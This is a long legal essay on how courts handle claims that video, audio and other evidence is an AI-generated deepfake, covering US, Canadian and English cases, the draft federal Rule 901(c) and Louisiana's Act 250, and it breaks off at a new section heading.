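Jurors usually judge a disputed video after hearing witnesses and talking to each other. In September 2023 the TRUE project, a Swansea University research group that studies trust in footage from ordinary people's phones, staged a mock trial to see what difference testimony and discussion make. The prosecution relied on a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, posted on Twitter. According to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial*, the investigative group Bellingcat had verified the video, and the defence argued that jurors should not rely on footage from an unknown person who could not testify.

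Jenkins and colleagues report that the mock jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they found the expert witness credible. The jurors spent most of their time on whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Deepfakes were not central to their deliberations, and they worried more about the missing person behind the camera.

The jurors asked where the video came from and listened to someone who had checked, which is a sensible way to assess a video that nobody can authenticate by eye. But the video was genuine and the expert was right, so the exercise cannot show whether expert testimony helps jurors tell real videos from fake ones. Jurors who trust a careful expert might trust a careless one just as readily. To find out, researchers would need to show some juries a fake video and give some an expert who reaches the wrong conclusion.

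Judges do not seem eager to rely on their eyes. About thirty judges, court administrators, lawyers and scholars met at Northwestern University in July 2025 to discuss AI in the courts. According to the Roberta Buffett Institute for Global Affairs' *Authenticity in Courts* (2025), the judges stressed that detecting deepfakes should not be their responsibility and asked what procedures and rules of evidence could establish authenticity instead.

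## Deciding whether a claim of fabrication deserves an inquiry

Before anyone examines a disputed recording, a judge has to decide whether the dispute justifies an inquiry. The American rules of evidence have no separate test for deepfake claims, so judges handle them the same way they handle ordinary objections. Most have held that the party making the claim must give some reason to doubt the particular recording, beyond the fact that deepfakes exist.

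The main reason not to open an inquiry on a bare denial is that anyone caught on camera would then have a reason to make one. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this problem. Audrey Mitchell describes an example, *Huang v. Tesla*, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Tesla would not admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing its Autopilot system was genuine, arguing that his fame might make him a target for deepfakes. The court objected that every famous person could then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deepfake".

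### A video with no history

In October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court decided *State v. Amyda*, which Brown (2026) describes in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as the defendant. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish its digital history. The trial court admitted the video and the jury convicted him.

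The defence argued that the prosecution could not authenticate the video without a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. The Supreme Court disagreed. Hruska (2026) notes that Iowa's Rule 5.901 sets the same low bar as the federal rule. It also allows circumstantial proof. The woman's detailed testimony was enough for a jury to find that the video showed what the prosecution claimed.

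The defence also relied on the best-evidence rule, which normally requires a party to produce the original recording to prove what it contains. Iowa's Rule 5.1003, like the federal Rule 1003, allows a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. The defence argued that this video was a copy and that the original was open to question because AI can now produce convincing fabrications. Its lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged that AI fabrication is a growing risk, but held that speculation alone does not raise a genuine question.

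If the argument had worked, it would have applied to every copied video. The best-evidence rule is also poorly suited to catching deepfakes, because a copy of a fabricated file can be accurate. Under Federal Rule 1004, a party who cannot obtain the original, or who lost it without bad faith, may prove its contents in other ways.

In two Ontario decisions from 2025 described by Kyla Lee, the courts also refused to treat the existence of deepfakes as a defence. In *R. v. Medow* the court accepted that the technology is real and improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In *R. v. Cheng* the court said that because people can manipulate electronic records, it had to consider carefully how much weight to give the exhibits. That approach suits the Ontario Court of Justice, which sits without juries, so the judge who hears a general warning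 about manipulation also weighs the evidence.

A ruling that a claim is speculative can go out of date. In *United States v. Schram* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit considered whether jurors might have seen images of computer-generated children rather than real ones. It called the danger speculative, "however serious it might be at some later date", relying partly on a 2023 report that people could still recognise even highly photorealistic generated images by eye. A judge could not safely assume that about an image made in 2026.

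### Whether recognition still separates real from fake

The woman in *Amyda* slept through the events, so she could vouch for the room and the people but not for what happened. A witness's memory also limited authentication in another Iowa case, *State v. Manning*. The prosecution had only a police body-camera recording of a shop's security footage, because the shop had sent the detective the wrong part of the original. According to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the officer's testimony alone could not authenticate the recording, but the victim's testimony could, though only up to the second time the victim hit the ground.

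New York's highest court was much less willing to rely on recognition in a four-to-three decision in February 2026. FBI agents had found three videos on the computer of a man who said he had hacked into a family's security camera. The videos appeared to show a mother's live-in boyfriend sexually abusing her 14-year-old daughter, and a family court found that the mother had failed to protect the girl. A police investigator testified that the family's living room matched the one in the videos, and the mother had identified her boyfriend and daughter in screenshots.

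Chief Judge Wilson (2026), in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, held for the majority that matching details such as a sofa was not enough to admit the videos. Deepfakes have made such matching "a more suspect form of authentication". Most fabricated videos start from real pictures of real people and places, so a matching sofa shows where the pictures came from without showing whether the events took place.

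The majority had other concerns. The hacker was facing prosecution, had cut the clips from a longer feed and never testified. About two and a half years passed between the recordings and their discovery. The FBI agent said he had noticed no signs of tampering, but nobody asked whether he had looked for any. New York also requires the party offering evidence to make a threshold showing that it is reliable. In 1999, the court applied that requirement to a shop's tape of a robbery and found the foundation inadequate, although an officer confirmed that the tape showed the shop's layout. The difference between New York and Iowa may therefore have as much to do with their rules as with their views of AI.

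In dissent, Judge Singas pointed to details that the hacker would have struggled to invent. Police found objects from the videos in a locked bedroom with no camera. In one video, the daughter rubbed her arm and the boyfriend asked if that was where she "got her shot". The video was dated shortly after she had received two vaccinations.

These details are much better evidence than the furniture. Anyone watching the camera feed could see the living room and build a fake around it. The hacker might also have overheard the family discussing the vaccinations, but would then have had to think to add a casual remark about them. The majority opinion is weaker because it does not discuss the vaccinations.

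Singas also argued that nobody could have fabricated such videos from scratch by 2022, when police obtained them. The majority replied that tools for making deepfakes had been widely available since 2017, and that in any case the party offering the videos had to show they were reliable. But the matching room, the people and the objects together are surely stronger evidence that the videos are genuine if the abuse would have been hard to fake at the time.

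Recognition therefore still helps to separate a genuine video from a good fake if it covers details a forger was unlikely to know. A stranger probably could not get the bedroom and the tattoo right, but a former partner with photographs of them could. In *Amyda*, the value of the woman's testimony depended partly on who else had such pictures, which was hard to establish without the device or the file's history. The video's age helps the prosecution, because the case number indicates that the appeal began in 2024, so the video predates the latest generators. The same testimony about a video made this year would be weaker proof.

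Testimony from someone who recognises the voice is even weaker evidence that a recording is genuine. In *United States v. Khalilian*, the defence said that a recording of threats could be a deepfake, and the prosecution proposed to call someone who knew the defendant's voice. According to Mitchell, the judge said this was "probably enough to get it in". But people mistake cloned voices for the real speaker most of the time, so such a witness does little to rule out a fake.

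### What has counted as a ground for doubt

Lee writes that a claim of fabrication needs supporting evidence, such as unexplained edits, gaps in a file's history, a missing original or someone with a reason to fabricate. The federal judges surveyed in 2026 also mentioned visible flaws and outside facts that contradict a recording. Some of these grounds are much stronger than others.

A visible anomaly takes little effort to find, since anyone with a copy can look for it. *Lee et al v. The City of Troy et al* (Hurd, 2021) was a suit over a 2018 arrest in New York State, which a barbershop's security camera had filmed. The police copy of the footage showed an officer knee Lamont Lee twice, while Lee's copy showed three knee strikes. The police copy came in two clips, with less than a second missing between them. At the end of the first clip, Lee's hat lay still beside the officer's knee. At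 the start of the second, it was at least a foot away and rolling. Judge Hurd pointed out that something had happened in between.

The hat showed that footage was missing, but not why. At a hearing in 2022, witnesses traced the history of both copies. The barbershop's co-owner had saved the footage to her phone in two overlapping clips because a call interrupted the recording. Lee's lawyers later joined the clips. A police technician needed several attempts to copy the footage from the shop's system. About an hour after he left, the co-owner found that the system had lost the original and everything else from the previous 30 days. Judge Suddaby (2022), in *Lee et al v. The City of Troy et al*, found the technician credible, and Lee did not argue that the police had fabricated their copy or destroyed the original on purpose.

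Evidence from outside a video can be a stronger sign of fabrication than a flaw in the image. Suppose a video appears to show a man threatening a neighbour at 9 p.m., but his employer's door log and two colleagues place him at work until 10. The alibi gives the judge a definite reason to ask whether the video is fake, or at least wrongly dated, but it does not prove either, because the log could be wrong or the colleagues could be lying.

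Missing footage and a possible motive for tampering were not enough to exclude a video in *United States v. Belt*, a murder case from South Dakota. A neighbour's security camera had recorded parts of a fatal assault, with gaps ranging from 24 seconds to more than 22 minutes. One gap of almost five minutes followed the last clip of the assault, and no footage showed the victim being run over. The defence said that another woman had driven the car. The camera's owner, who died before the trial, was that woman's aunt and had been able to access the footage through her phone.

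Judge Grasz (2026) held for the majority in *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* that the gaps in the video affected its weight, not its admissibility. The footage matched what witnesses said about the fire, the shouting and the arrival of a police officer. The gaps also appeared in stretches where nothing was happening, which made selective deletion less likely. Judge Kelly replied in dissent that nobody had explained the gaps. The FBI agent who downloaded the footage did not know the camera's make or the app's name, and no evidence showed whether the camera recorded continuously or only when it detected movement.

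Kelly has the better argument about the investigation. The agent had the owner's phone and her consent to download the footage, so it should have been easy to find out what the app was and how it worked. The case for excluding the video is less clear, because a judge can see a serious unanswered question and still think a reasonable jury could find the footage genuine. In July 2026 the full court refused to rehear the case. A separate opinion in the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* order argued that advances in AI video should make courts stricter about the foundation required for video evidence, and that missing content on this scale "requires an explanation".

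A missing original is usually a weak ground for an inquiry by itself. In *Manning* the state blamed the loss on the shop's mistake, and in *Troy* a security system lost everything it held. Originals also disappear because people change phones, and many systems routinely delete old footage. The loss is more suspicious if the party offering the copy controlled the original, knew it mattered and cannot say what happened to it.

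### Making the accusation in front of the jury

An opponent who fails to keep a recording out of evidence may still attack it before the jury. At the *Troy* trial, the defence accused Lee of manufacturing his copy of the recording or called its own version the "official" one nine times over three days. It had no expert or other evidence that anyone had added the third knee strike, but the jury found for the officers.

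Hurd threw out the verdict and granted a new trial. Lee's side had produced its new version only eleven days before trial, which left the defence too little time to find an expert in the ordinary way. But the defence could have asked the court for a delay or for permission to call an expert late. Neither side raised the dispute with the judge until about half an hour before the trial.

Suddaby records that by the 2022 hearing, the officers accepted Lee's copy as a "fair and accurate" depiction of the arrest and no longer intended to use their own copy to depict it. The jury had therefore heard repeated accusations against the more complete recording. We can't tell whether these accusations changed the verdict, because the jurors also had reason to consider Lee's resistance during the arrest, and the defence lawyer had improperly suggested that Lee had come from New York City to win money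 from local people.

Other judges have disagreed about how much support an accusation needs. The judge in *Peterson* refused to allow a demonstration of how text messages can be faked, which had no link to the case. But at Guy Reffitt's trial over the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, the judge let the defence ask an FBI agent whether AI might have manipulated a video. According to Mitchell, the defence had not objected when the video was admitted and could give no basis for the suggestion.

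*Peterson* is the safer approach. Asking a witness whether AI could have made a video could weaken genuine evidence whatever the witness answers, just as the general warning did in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment. Judges should still let lawyers test where a recording came from, for example by asking an officer to say who had the phone before the police did.

At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin, prosecutors wanted to enlarge a video on an iPad. The court had already admitted the video, but the defence objected that Apple's pinch-to-zoom function uses AI to manipulate the picture. The judge put the burden on the prosecution, which had to show through an expert that zooming would not alter the underlying footage. It had no expert ready, so it could not zoom in, as Mitchell recounts.

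The objection had some basis, because software that enlarges a digital picture has to calculate extra pixels, which can change how a small detail looks. It is reasonable to expect the party using a tool to explain what it does. But the defence did not have to show that zooming would change anything important in this video, while the prosecution had to find an expert in the middle of a trial. The judge could instead have compared the enlarged picture with the original frame to see whether the disputed detail appeared in both.

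### When the challenger cannot afford to investigate

Requiring a reason to suspect fabrication before opening an inquiry favours people who can pay to find one. A defendant may know that a recorded confession is fake but have no alibi because they were home alone, and the original file may be on the accuser's phone. An examiner might find signs of editing, but the defendant may struggle to persuade a court to pay for one without already having such signs.

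Experts are scarce as well as expensive. Judge Troutman's dissent in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* cites a 2020 article estimating that only a handful of people were qualified to assess alleged deepfake videos in court. Even Hany Farid, a professor and leading expert on detection, says deepfakes now evade the tools he built, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). An expert report may also fail to persuade the court. Mitchell writes that in *Valenti v. Dfinity*, a class action, the plaintiff offered an expert report saying that videos of its lawyer were deepfakes, but the court treated the allegation as a sign that the lawyers were protecting themselves.

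The objection is weaker if courts accept reasons that are inexpensive to produce, as most of the surveyed federal judges would. In *Troy*, for example, anyone who watched closely could see the rolling hat. A defendant can also deny under oath that the recording is genuine. Federal Rule 104(d) lets an accused person testify on a preliminary question without facing cross-examination on the other issues in the case, though it does not specify whether prosecutors may use that testimony later.

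Making the proponent prove every recording genuine would also hurt people without money. Singas warned that if a defendant had a video that proved an alibi and the prosecution called it a deepfake, the defendant might have to hire an expert or give up the right not to testify. Troutman thought most local child protection agencies could not afford an expert either. Both dissenters feared that the requirement would harm abused children, who might have to testify about the videos themselves.

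It would be fairer to require the proponent to hand over the file in its original format, say who supplied it and disclose any known edits before the challenger has to give a reason for doubting it. A few of the surveyed judges would also start by asking the proponent for more information. For someone who still has the recording on a phone, meeting this requirement would cost far less than hiring an expert. It would not have helped much in *Amyda*, where the police had neither the device nor a digital history to hand over. In a case like that, the defence can still ask who sent the video, who had pictures of the room and who had a reason to fake it.

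## Who must prove what: the draft federal rule on suspected deepfakes

Most federal judges would want a reason before looking into a claim that evidence was fabricated, but no federal rule specifies how good that reason must be or what should happen after they hear it. Draft Rule 901(c) would settle both points. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has written the draft but not yet proposed it, and the latest text is in Furman's May 2026 report.

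An opponent who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, would have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If the opponent does so, the proponent would have to show that the item is "more likely than not authentic" before the judge could admit it.

The ordinary test for authenticity in Rule 901(a) requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that a recording is genuine. The opponent's test uses the same standard, but for a finding that the recording is fabricated. Both tests can be met when reasonable jurors could disagree. Under the existing rule, such a recording goes to the jury, but under the draft the judge would first decide whether it is probably real. If the opponent has no evidence of fabrication, the existing rule would still apply.

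### What the opponent must show

Calling a recording a deepfake would not be enough to make the other side prove it is real. The draft's explanatory note says that a party should not have to begin by proving that every recording it offers is real. But at the May meeting it was unclear how much more an opponent would need. Furman thought a defendant might meet the requirement fairly easily, for example by swearing that he was not the person in the government's video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find such a statement sufficient.

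Much of the rule's effect depends on whether a sworn denial is enough to challenge a recording. If it is, anyone willing to risk perjury can make the other side prove that the recording is genuine. If it isn't, someone whose cloned voice confesses to a theft may have no way to challenge the recording, because the denial is all they have. Shapiro asked how anyone could make the required showing if AI fakes are as hard to detect as the draft assumes. Capra acknowledged the difficulty and pointed to clues such as which device an item came from and whether it was among other, genuine items. Those clues are usually on a phone that the person challenging the item does not have.

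The draft would not help the opponent get the phone. In an April 2026 memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra wrote that Rule 901(c) is not about discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. The memo also describes *United States v. Martinez*, in which a defendant claimed that wiretap recordings were altered or AI-generated and asked to inspect the original equipment. The judge refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and the defendant could make his argument to the jury. Capra disliked this result because it lets a bare accusation reach jurors. The draft would deal with that problem, but the defendant might still need the inspection to find the evidence that would entitle him to an inquiry.

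The opponent may also face stricter limits on the evidence it can use. Capra said the judge would assess the opponent's showing under Rule 104(b), which normally limits the judge to evidence the jury could hear. The proponent would answer under Rule 104(a), which lets the judge consider nearly anything.

The first step would also probably save less work than Capra hopes. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a casino over a scuffle with its security staff said that someone had inserted words he never spoke into the surveillance video, and he pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in it. The police supplied a declaration that they could not have added anything, the casino supplied a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage and found no sign of alteration. Capra suggested that a fixed standard might have spared the court some of this effort. But the man had a visible flaw to point to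 and could have sworn to what he did and didn't say, and many judges would probably think that enough to ask for the same material.

### What the proponent must answer

Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence about a disputed voicemail and thinks there is a 40% chance it is genuine. A witness recognises the voice, and a reasonable juror could believe the witness. Under Rule 901(a), the authenticity objection fails, and the judge may have to admit the voicemail. The draft rule would require the judge to exclude it if the opponent has made the first showing.

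If the judge's estimates are accurate, 100 voicemails like this one would include 60 fakes and 40 genuine messages, and the jury would hear none of them. If the judge instead thought each voicemail 60% likely to be genuine, the jury would hear all 100, including 40 fakes. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the proponent loses and the jury doesn't hear the voicemail.

The same standard applies whoever offers the recording, which could be harsh on a defendant. Suppose the voicemail is an alibi and the prosecution says it is fake. A juror who thought there was a 40% chance it was real would have to acquit, since that is far more than a reasonable doubt, but under the draft the juror would never hear it. Defendants already have to meet the preponderance standard for other kinds of evidence, such as expert testimony, and the draft would also keep out prosecution recordings that are probably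 fake. But wrongly excluding an alibi is worse than wrongly excluding most other recordings, and the draft makes no allowance for that.

The proponent could not meet the higher standard just by using one of the methods listed in Rule 901(b). According to the note, a witness with knowledge will not "ordinarily" be enough, because the witness could be honestly mistaken. That is a good reason to distrust someone who only recognises a voice, but a less convincing one for someone who filmed an event and has had the phone ever since. The note does not distinguish between the two or list what would be enough.

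*Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 Virginia case about a settlement agreement, shows how the two steps would interact. The defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Capra told the May meeting that the draft would change the result, but it would do so only if the defendant had some evidence of fabrication. If the defendant had merely denied the call, the draft would have helped the plaintiff, who could have relied on the same witness without a hearing on fabrication.

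Capra's main argument for involving the judge is that judges will see many disputed recordings and get better at assessing them, while jurors see only one case. But the judges and lawyers in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's experiment were no better than anyone else at spotting fakes, and a judge who admits a good fake will rarely find out. Judges do have other advantages, because they can read an expert's report that the jury may never see, order a party to explain where a file came from, and take a week to think.

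Even if the judge admitted the evidence, an opponent could still present evidence of fabrication to the jury. Furman compared this to a disputed confession, where the defendant may still argue to the jury that police coerced it after the judge rules that they did not. The draft has no clause on lawyers who tell jurors that nothing on a screen can be trusted. According to its note, judges can already exclude evidence offered for that purpose under Rule 403 and stop lawyers from making baseless accusations.

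### Notice and certified records

Unless the court orders otherwise, an opponent who plans to present evidence of fabrication must give reasonable notice before trial. Capra considered a fixed deadline, such as 30 days, but thought judges would have to make exceptions in most cases. At the May meeting, members agreed that the notice need not be in writing and should give all other parties a chance to respond.

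Shapiro predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because defendants do not like to reveal their strategy, and that prosecutors might have to stop a trial to find an expert. Furman agreed that courts enforce notice less strictly against defendants than against the government. Capra answered, correctly, that prosecutors would need only the usual minimal proof until the defendant produced some evidence of fabrication. But a defendant could produce that evidence on the second day of trial.

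The draft also covers self-authenticating items under Rule 902, such as newspapers and certified copies. In the earlier example of the bar fight, the examiner's certificate would not be enough to admit the clip if the defence had evidence that someone fabricated it with AI before it reached the phone.

### Which fakes the rule would cover

The draft defines generative AI as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content, including images, sound, video and text. The wording comes from a 2023 executive order. One committee member said he couldn't tell what the definition was supposed to cover, and pointed out that these systems can also turn genuine material into something else.

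The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules chose the word "generative" partly on the advice of law professor Rebecca Delfino. In a report the committee quotes, Delfino warns that a rule about AI in general could cover an automatic transcript or a security video that someone had merely sharpened. Capra accepts that the narrower term may miss some fakes, but thinks standard tools will detect those fakes more easily.

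Under the narrower term, opponents must show both that the evidence is fake and how someone made it. A man with a solid alibi can show that a video of him is false but may not know whether its maker used generative AI, ordinary editing software or an actor. A sympathetic judge might infer that AI was the most likely explanation, but the draft contains no instruction to do so. The false evidence in the Texas *Hernandez* case might have fallen outside the rule because nobody has established how the informant made it.

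The draft rule could also hold the same forged document to a higher standard if AI wrote it than if a person typed it. Kira Antell of the Justice Department told the May meeting that people seeking disability or veterans' benefits may fake medical reports with AI or with Microsoft Word. The department was preparing a survey of administrative law judges, who hear such claims, to find out whether the method matters to them.

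Furman asked whether the rule should cover every kind of fake, which would remove the need for a definition. Capra resisted because a rule that broad would disturb settled law on matters such as social media posts. Congress's Take It Down Act of 2025 covers forged intimate images made by any "computer-generated or technological means". A similar phrase in Rule 901(c), limited to images, sound and video, would avoid arguments about software and leave the law on written documents unchanged. It would also let opponents challenge more recordings that are genuine but were innocently edited.

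### Other ways to divide the burden

Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, who is a lawyer and computer science professor, proposed a different Rule 901(c). Once the opponent made a showing of fabrication, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect on the opponent. According to EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, Capra rejected the idea.

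Like the committee's draft, this version puts most of the burden on the proponent after the first showing, and it is meant to keep out fakes, especially inflammatory ones. Its weakness is that a video of a murder, for example, is extremely valuable if genuine and worthless if fake, so the judge has to estimate the chance that it is genuine before balancing anything. The test gives no guidance on what to do if that chance is 40%. But it is more flexible than a fixed cut-off. A judge could admit the doubtful alibi voicemail because admitting it would harm the prosecution less than excluding it would harm the defendant.

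Delfino would go further and move the decision on authenticity from the jury to the judge. Judges would take on more of the work, and the losing side would have no chance to persuade the jury. This design also does the most to protect genuine recordings from the liar's dividend, because a lawyer could no longer invite jurors to reject a recording that the judge had found genuine. But if the judge was wrong, nobody at the trial could correct the mistake. Judges and lawyers perform poorly when they rely on their own eyes and ears, so it seems safer to let the jury hear the dispute as well.

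Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would require the opponent to give a "specific, articulable basis" for the challenge. The phrase suggests a good reason rather than formal proof. That would make it easier for opponents who can't afford an expert to challenge fakes, so fewer fakes would be admitted unchallenged. However, proponents of genuine recordings would have to answer more challenges. About a third of the surveyed judges who described the least they would accept said a reasoned argument would be enough, so the committee's draft would be stricter than what those judges say they would require.

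William Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge, has called for ten new rules on AI evidence, according to ACEDS's *A Judge Just Called for 10 New Rules on AI Evidence*. Several rules could address problems that a single rule leaves open, but the rulemaking would take considerable work. The committee has been studying AI since 2023 and has not yet finished two rules.

No version of the draft rule can help a person who isn't there to object. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, gave NBC News the example of a spouse who clones their partner's voice, records a threat and uses it to request a restraining order. Schlegel said the judge "will sign every single time". If the judge hears only from the person asking for the order, there is no opponent to make a first showing, so the judge would have to ask, unprompted, where the recording came from.

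### Why the committee has waited

In 2024 the committee first followed Capra's advice to postpone any rule and keep studying deepfakes. The e-Discovery Team essay *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (2024) objected that Capra had cited two articles to show that the danger was overblown, one of them from 2019. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) reports that the committee agreed that November to draft two rules, one on deepfakes and one on machine-generated evidence. The committee published only the rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, for comment.

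Capra had earlier written that Rule 901(c) would rarely apply, because he could find no reported deepfake cases. By April 2026 he had found several, including the New York decision on the videos from a hacked security camera, in which a dissenting judge quoted the committee's draft with approval. Five of the public comments on Rule 707 also asked for a rule on deepfakes, although Rule 707 does not cover them. One came from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. It warned that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene.

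Capra suggested publishing the draft in the summer of 2026 and withdrawing it a year later if deepfakes had not become a problem. Even on that timetable, the rule could not have taken effect before December 1, 2028. One member objected that the committee normally publishes rules when it is ready to propose them, and that lawyers would misunderstand a draft published to gather information. But the committee had published Rule 707 on much the same basis.

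The members who wanted to wait pointed out that few of the judges surveyed had seen a deepfake challenge, that courts have long handled forgeries under the ordinary rules, and that presenting a fake is already a crime. Shapiro added that a special rule might encourage lawyers to raise the issue, which would delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also said the contest between the software that makes fakes and the software that detects them might look completely different in two years.

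The law professor Ed Cheng makes a more fundamental argument for leaving the rules alone, in an essay quoted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. If convincing fakes become common, Cheng writes, people will stop trusting recordings automatically and look instead at who is offering them. Jurors will make mistakes in the meantime, but they also overestimate the reliability of eyewitnesses, and the law generally relies on cross-examination and experts to correct such mistakes.

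Capra replied that jurors could be fooled for a long time before they adjusted, and that a general loss of trust would affect real recordings as well as fake ones, when the aim is to tell them apart. Both replies are persuasive. The comparison with eyewitnesses is also not very reassuring, because mistaken eyewitnesses have helped to convict many innocent people. But Cheng is right that where a recording came from is often better evidence than how it looks. A judge applying the second step of Rule 901(c) would have to rely on much the same information.

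The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft, and another member urged vigilance. Furman thought AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and especially powerful when jurors can see or hear them. But because the members were so divided, he proposed hearing from technical experts and trial lawyers at the autumn meeting, even though this meant another year's delay, and nobody objected. In *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, Overley (2026) described the delay as dramatic.

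Considering federal courts alone, waiting was reasonable, because there were few challenges and judges can already refuse to investigate a bare claim that evidence is fake. The case for acting depends more on the risk of future fakes and on the states, many of which copy the federal rules and whose family courts may be seeing more fakes. The slow rulemaking process strengthens that case, because a committee that waits for a wave of fakes will then need more than two years to respond. But a badly worded rule would take just as long to fix.

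Meanwhile, the committee that supervises the rulemaking process unanimously approved the amendment to Rule 104 for publication, with a minor revision (Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, 2026). The amendment would remove the phrase "proof sufficient to support a finding" from Rule 104(b) without changing the standard of proof. Similar words would remain in Rule 901(a) and the draft Rule 901(c), so courts would have two phrases for essentially the same test. Some lawyers would no doubt argue that the phrases mean different things, which the committee could prevent by using the same wording in Rules 104 and 901.

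### The Boston symposium

The committee scheduled its autumn meeting for October 15, 2026, in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). It planned one panel of AI experts and another of civil and criminal trial lawyers. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which campaigns on court rules for companies and defence lawyers, asked for a broader discussion. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* proposed that the symposium consider whether lawyers can properly test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

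OpenAI told the judiciary that even with further technical progress, nobody may find a scientific method for spotting every fake, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026). International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that Meta also warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for American courts. Both companies make tools that generate images and video, so they know the technology well. They also have an interest in whether courts and legislatures believe reliable detection is possible, because those that do might require the companies to provide it.

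If OpenAI is right, there is less reason to wait for better detectors, as Shapiro had urged. But the draft's first step also becomes harder to justify as written, because opponents will seldom be able to prove fabrication from the file alone. They would have to rely on alibis, motives, missing originals and their own sworn statements. The committee could say in its note that a detailed sworn denial may be enough to satisfy the first step, particularly when the proponent controls the original file. More proponents would then have to explain where their recordings came from, which is usually easier than it is for an opponent to prove that a convincing recording is fake.

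The symposium does not seem to have brought the committee closer to a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes worries about the burden on trial lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. It reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. If they shelve the draft, federal judges can still ask the party challenging the evidence for a reason before opening an inquiry, but they will have no higher standard to apply to the evidence when that reason is good.

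## Rules and guidance already adopted in American states and other countries

Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to check evidence before offering it in court, without waiting for the federal committee to act. The law firm Jones Walker calls this the first statewide framework for AI-generated evidence. Courts in New South Wales make witnesses declare that AI did not write their testimony, and Canadian judges have new guidance on applying existing law. These measures work best against carelessness, and a determined forger could get past most of them.

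### Making lawyers check

Louisiana's duty comes from Act 250, a general revision of the state's Code of Civil Procedure that also covers subpoenas and custody cases. The act passed both chambers with no votes against, and the governor signed it on June 11, 2025, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025).

Article 371 of Louisiana's Code of Civil Procedure already barred lawyers from knowingly producing false evidence. The Act, whose text appears in the Louisiana State Law Institute's *LSLI Disposition Sheet for the Code of Civil Procedure* (2025), adds that this includes evidence "artificially generated or altered by any means". Lawyers must also use "reasonable diligence" to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer violates the article by offering false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing that fact, if the lawyer knew it or would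 have known after a reasonable check. The lawyer can be punished for contempt of court and can also face professional discipline.

The Act therefore punishes carelessness as well as dishonesty. Under the old wording, a lawyer who never asked where a client's video came from had not knowingly offered anything false. The new duty in the article covers all evidence, although the Louisiana Legislature's summary suggests that it covers only evidence "that may be false or artificially manipulated". For an ordinary photograph of a dented car, a reasonable check may be no more than asking the client who took it and when.

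Louisiana's Act 250 also avoids a problem in the draft federal Rule 901(c), which would cover only fakes made with generative AI. The act treats a medical report forged in a word processor the same as one written by a chatbot. However, "artificially manipulated" could also describe a photograph that a client has merely brightened, so a cautious lawyer will have to disclose harmless edits too.

The Act does not define reasonable diligence. Lawyers in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's experiment were no better than other people at recognising synthetic media, so watching a clip closely is a weak check except against crude fakes. A lawyer would learn more by asking to see the file on the phone that recorded it and comparing its date with the client's story. Anyone who watched the crude, looping videos in *Mendones* with some care would have had questions, and a Louisiana lawyer who filed them would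 probably have violated Article 371. But the plaintiffs represented themselves, and the article governs only lawyers.

A client can also deceive a careful lawyer. Suppose an employee clones a supervisor's voice, plays the fake threat through a speaker and records it on a phone. The lawyer asks to see the phone and finds an original recording with ordinary metadata and the right date. The employee's account matches the recording because the employee invented both. The fake still reaches the court, even though the lawyer has probably done everything the Act requires.

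In England and Wales, the judiciary updated its AI guidance for judges on October 31, 2025. Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* quotes a passage that makes lawyers responsible for everything they put before a court and professionally obliged to ensure that it is "accurate and appropriate". This duty is broader than Louisiana's because it covers legal arguments as well as evidence, but it has the same weakness, since a lawyer who has questioned a client and believed the answers could reasonably claim to have met it.

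Recordings are much harder to check than case citations, because any lawyer can look up a case to see whether it exists, but there is no similar index of genuine voicemails. Lawyers have most visibly got into trouble with AI over citations. Judge Marcel (2025), in *In re Sanctions Order of Kenney*, upheld a Louisiana court's sanctions on a lawyer who had filed case citations invented by AI.

### Raising suspicions before trial

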